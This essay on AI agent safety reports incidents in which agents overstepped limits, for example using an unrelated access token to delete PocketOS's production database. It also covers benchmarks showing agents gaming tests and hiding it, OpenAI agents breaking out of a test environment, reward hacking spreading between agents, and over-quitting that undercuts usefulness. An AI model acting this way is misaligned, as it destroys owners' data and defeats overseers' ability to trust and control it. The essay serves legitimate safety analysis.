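In February 2026, an agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It ran a command that removes everything listed in an outdated record of the site's infrastructure. The command deleted the production database and its automatic backups. A day later, the owner got the data back from a copy held by Amazon's support team.

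The DataTalks.Club case is almost certainly an error, since the move would have gone at least as well without the loss of the production database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of agent incidents, lists it as an action on the wrong target.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted under the name lifeof_jer. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. The agent looked for a fix without asking and found an access token in an unrelated file.

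The token allowed far more than the task required. In nine seconds, a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, deleted the database and the backups stored beside it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions.

This case seems to involve both causes. An agent meant to finish its task does better by getting around a credential error than by stopping to report it, so the objective probably led the agent to the token. Losing the production data did not help with the staging task. The "confession" in Crane's title is a list of safety rules that the agent said it had broken. It is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterward, when Crane asked for an explanation.

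The clearest steering occurred in a test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Deleting the file freed more space than sparing it would have, so the harmful choice scored better.

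In all three real cases, the owner's instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because somebody had a copy the agent couldn't reach. Three cases are too few to tell how often such a copy exists, and an owner who lost everything might have been less willing to write about it.

Larger collections of incidents don't settle which cause is more common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* covers 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm outside a test. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. Of all 199 incidents, 27 involved an agent going beyond its task and 25 involved a wrong target. The first category roughly resembles steering and the second error, but an agent can go beyond its task without gaining anything from the harm.

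*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and separates harm that occurred from harm that researchers only demonstrated. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users, including 622 destructive actions. A language model rated 121 reports as severe, but nobody has verified them. Neither collection counts the tasks that agents completed safely or how often human engineers delete live data by mistake, so they can't provide an exposure ratio.

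### Cheating rates and what they say about objectives

Researchers can measure how often agents exploit a faulty objective by giving them tasks where cheating is possible. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, as in the storage example.

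GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Such a wide range, even within one company, suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The rates don't show whether better objectives, better training examples or something else made the difference.

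Even the lowest cheating rate is high for an agent that works all day. An agent with a 0.8% rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks if those tasks resembled Gray Swan's.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in 12.6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released before Fable. Those were cybersecurity tests of older models, so the figures can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's. The models often didn't admit the cheating when questioned, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check.

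*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the concern that cheating on easy tasks predicts worse behavior when more is at stake. This concern has some experimental support. InternetUA cites August research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

A penalty for cheating covers only the cheating that the designer can detect. Reading a model's written reasoning can help with detection. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit justification in that reasoning. But training against the reasoning can make it less reliable as evidence. Google reported in October 2026 that penalizing a model's written reasoning had made the model's shortcuts less visible.

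A developer can also tell the agent not to cheat. The developer can test whether this prevents only the tricks that the instruction describes by planting exploits in ordinary tasks and varying how much the instruction reveals about them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for command-line tasks. A program detects when the agent uses a planted exploit, so no person or other model has to notice it.

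For known dangers such as deletion, restricting the agent's permissions is more reliable than a penalty or an instruction. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction. If the agent's password had given it read-only access to the database, the freeze would have held regardless of the agent's objective.

### Finding a baseline for a new task

Quantilizers and penalties on visit frequencies both limit how far a system departs from acceptable behavior, so they need a record of such behavior. A company may have one for routine work. For example, it could log how its engineers restart a service and have the agent stay close to those logs. But it has no logs for a task that nobody there has done before, and people often want an agent most for such tasks. An older agent isn't necessarily a safe baseline either, because it may take the same shortcut, just as the earlier version of GPT-4o already flattered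 users.

Even with good logs, someone has to decide which actions count as the same. If the comparison uses the exact text, almost every command an agent writes is new, so the agent would seem to depart from the baseline constantly. If the comparison uses broad types such as "delete a table", the agent can look normal when it shouldn't. The developers in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* routinely deleted temporary tables, so deleting the customer table would look ordinary too.

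Limits on single actions also weaken over a sequence. PocketOS lost its database because an agent took a token from an unrelated file, used it on the cloud provider and deleted a volume. Even if a limit lets each step become only modestly more likely, the whole sequence can still become far more likely, as with the three drivers who block a canyon road. Limiting complete plans avoids this, but it requires a baseline for those plans, which is even harder to find.

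A company without a baseline can still treat reversible actions as the default. The agent could freely read files, work on a copy of the database and prepare a change, but would need approval to apply it. This slows the work somewhat, and the company has to know which actions are reversible, but not how an engineer would have done the task. Sending an email or making a payment isn't reversible, even if every file has a backup.

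### Agents that should stop

Asking for approval is a form of abstention, and models often learn that abstaining isn't rewarded. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained to score well will always guess. If a wrong answer instead lost 9 points, under Chow's rule the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure.

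Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding a few special tests for false answers would leave the incentive to guess in place. Agents have the same incentive if their developers grade them only on completed tasks. Stopping to ask which database to delete counts as a failure, just as deleting the wrong one does, but guessing has a chance of success.

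*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable because of a missing detail or a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but didn't abstain when it wasn't.

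Those models are now old, and wrong actions do more damage than wrong answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 more recent models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and stop in the other, which differs only by one problem, such as conflicting records. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

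The best model scored 59.5%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped properly in 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. They refused about as often when an action would change something (63%) as when the task only involved giving information (62%).

When the warning sign appeared during a task, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already read it in a tool's output, like the driverless car that detected flood water and kept going. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping at that point is no longer safe, because the traveler has no flight. An agent should confirm that it can finish a task before it takes the first step it can't undo.

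The problem extends to robotics. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 instructions for robots. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant several objects. More reasoning didn't clearly help, and may have led models to invent a workaround.

Telling agents when to stop has better results. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with vague instructions. Telling agents only that they could quit raised their safety scores by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing the situations in which they must quit, such as when they can't rule out harm, raised the scores by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness scores by only 0.03.

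The table shows how much the effect of the list varied.

| Model | Share of tasks quit | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The loss of helpfulness would probably be larger in ordinary work. Every task in the test was deliberately vague and risky, so quitting was often the right response, and most of the models weren't very helpful to begin with. An agent that quit 72% of its ordinary tasks would be of little use. Another limitation is that the same language model judged both safety and helpfulness. Still, the list is easy to add, and a company can measure how often its own agents quit harmless tasks.

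### Detection in teams of agents

A detector that checks every action an agent takes raises many more false alarms than one that checks a single recommendation. Suppose it catches 95% of disastrous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a task of 200 actions, it reduces the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.1%, but it also interrupts 87% of safe tasks. If it checks only the two actions in each task that the agent can't undo, it interrupts about 2% of safe tasks.

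Companies increasingly divide long tasks among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents often notice fewer problems than single agents do. The study compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Within each comparison, every agent ran on the same Anthropic model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients, the fewest that would meet the first goal, cost $1,445 per patient on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points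 with two other models and small with the remaining two.

The main reason was *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix this when they did. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

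In the other task, the agents built a news recommender meant to attract views and avoid misinformation. Half of the test articles were misinformation, but ranking them by actual views would have filled 72% of the top 50 places with it, an exposure ratio of 1.44 compared with random choice. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, by 3 to 17 percentage points. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task but the largest on the sepsis task, so a developer can't predict a team's behavior from one test. Diffusion of responsibility was also a less consistent explanation than in the sepsis task.

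Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Teams did best when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and wrote a safety requirements document before dividing up the work. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, and most of the recommender teams close to it. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

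Agents in a team can also learn bad behavior from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

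The behavior carried over to new problems, where the agents had no submissions to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. A monitor that labels a cheat as rejected but leaves it in the shared record may therefore encourage other agents to cheat. The company should remove the cheat and be wary of reusing agents that have seen it.

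### Whether more capable agents will be safer

Some of these problems may shrink as agents improve, because a capable agent can investigate a hazard in ways that a routing app can't. Waze couldn't determine from speed readings why a street was empty, but an agent can open a database and see customers' orders from that morning. In Gray Swan's results, some of the newest models cheat least, which is encouraging. In Liu and colleagues' tests, newer Claude models were better at stopping than older ones by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22.

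The opposing view is that a more capable agent is also a stronger optimizer, so it finds harmful options that a weaker one would miss. MIRI notes that agents' exploits now involve more steps, and more complicated ones. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A weaker agent couldn't have cheated that way. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families are also better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

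Both views can be right about the same agent. Suppose a stronger agent finds a harmful shortcut in 60% of tasks, up from 10%, and rejects it 95% of the time, up from 50%. The share of tasks that end in harm falls from 5% to 3%. If it rejects the shortcut only 90% of the time, the share rises to 6%. So the agent's ability to recognize harmful shortcuts has to improve faster than its ability to find them. It also has to act on what it recognizes, and an agent scored only on speed has no reason to leave a database intact even if it knows the data are real.

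The current evidence supports the optimistic view mainly for hazards that developers already test for. It is much weaker for unfamiliar hazards, where a company still needs limits that work when the agent's judgment fails. The table shows how the earlier measures would have to change.

| Measure | What carries over | What needs to change | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio | Comparing the agent with a baseline on the same tasks | Count whole tasks, and report those with live access separately | Nobody knows how people would have done the task |
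| Clean trials | About 3/*p* trials to rule out a risk of *p* | Use independent tasks and realistic data | The agent can alter the test or the report |
| Penalties and bans | A penalty works if the harm occurs in practice and the score registers it | Enforce bans through permissions | The agent finds an exploit that nobody described |
| Staying near a baseline | Logs of routine work | Compare complete plans, and make reversible actions the default | The task is new, or harmful commands look ordinary in the logs |
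| Anomaly detection | Checking where the danger is greatest | Check before irreversible actions, and make one agent responsible for the whole result | The checker has the same blind spots, or other agents copy the cheat it caught |
| Abstention | Stopping when the expected harm exceeds the benefit | List when to quit, and grade stopping above a damaging attempt | The agent sees the warning and continues, or notices it too late |
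| Asking a person | Sending unusual cases to somebody who can judge them | Ask only about actions that the agent can't undo | People turn off approvals to save time |
| Backups | Recovering from a hazard nobody foresaw | Keep a copy that none of the agent's passwords can reach | The harm is a payment or a leak, which no copy can reverse |
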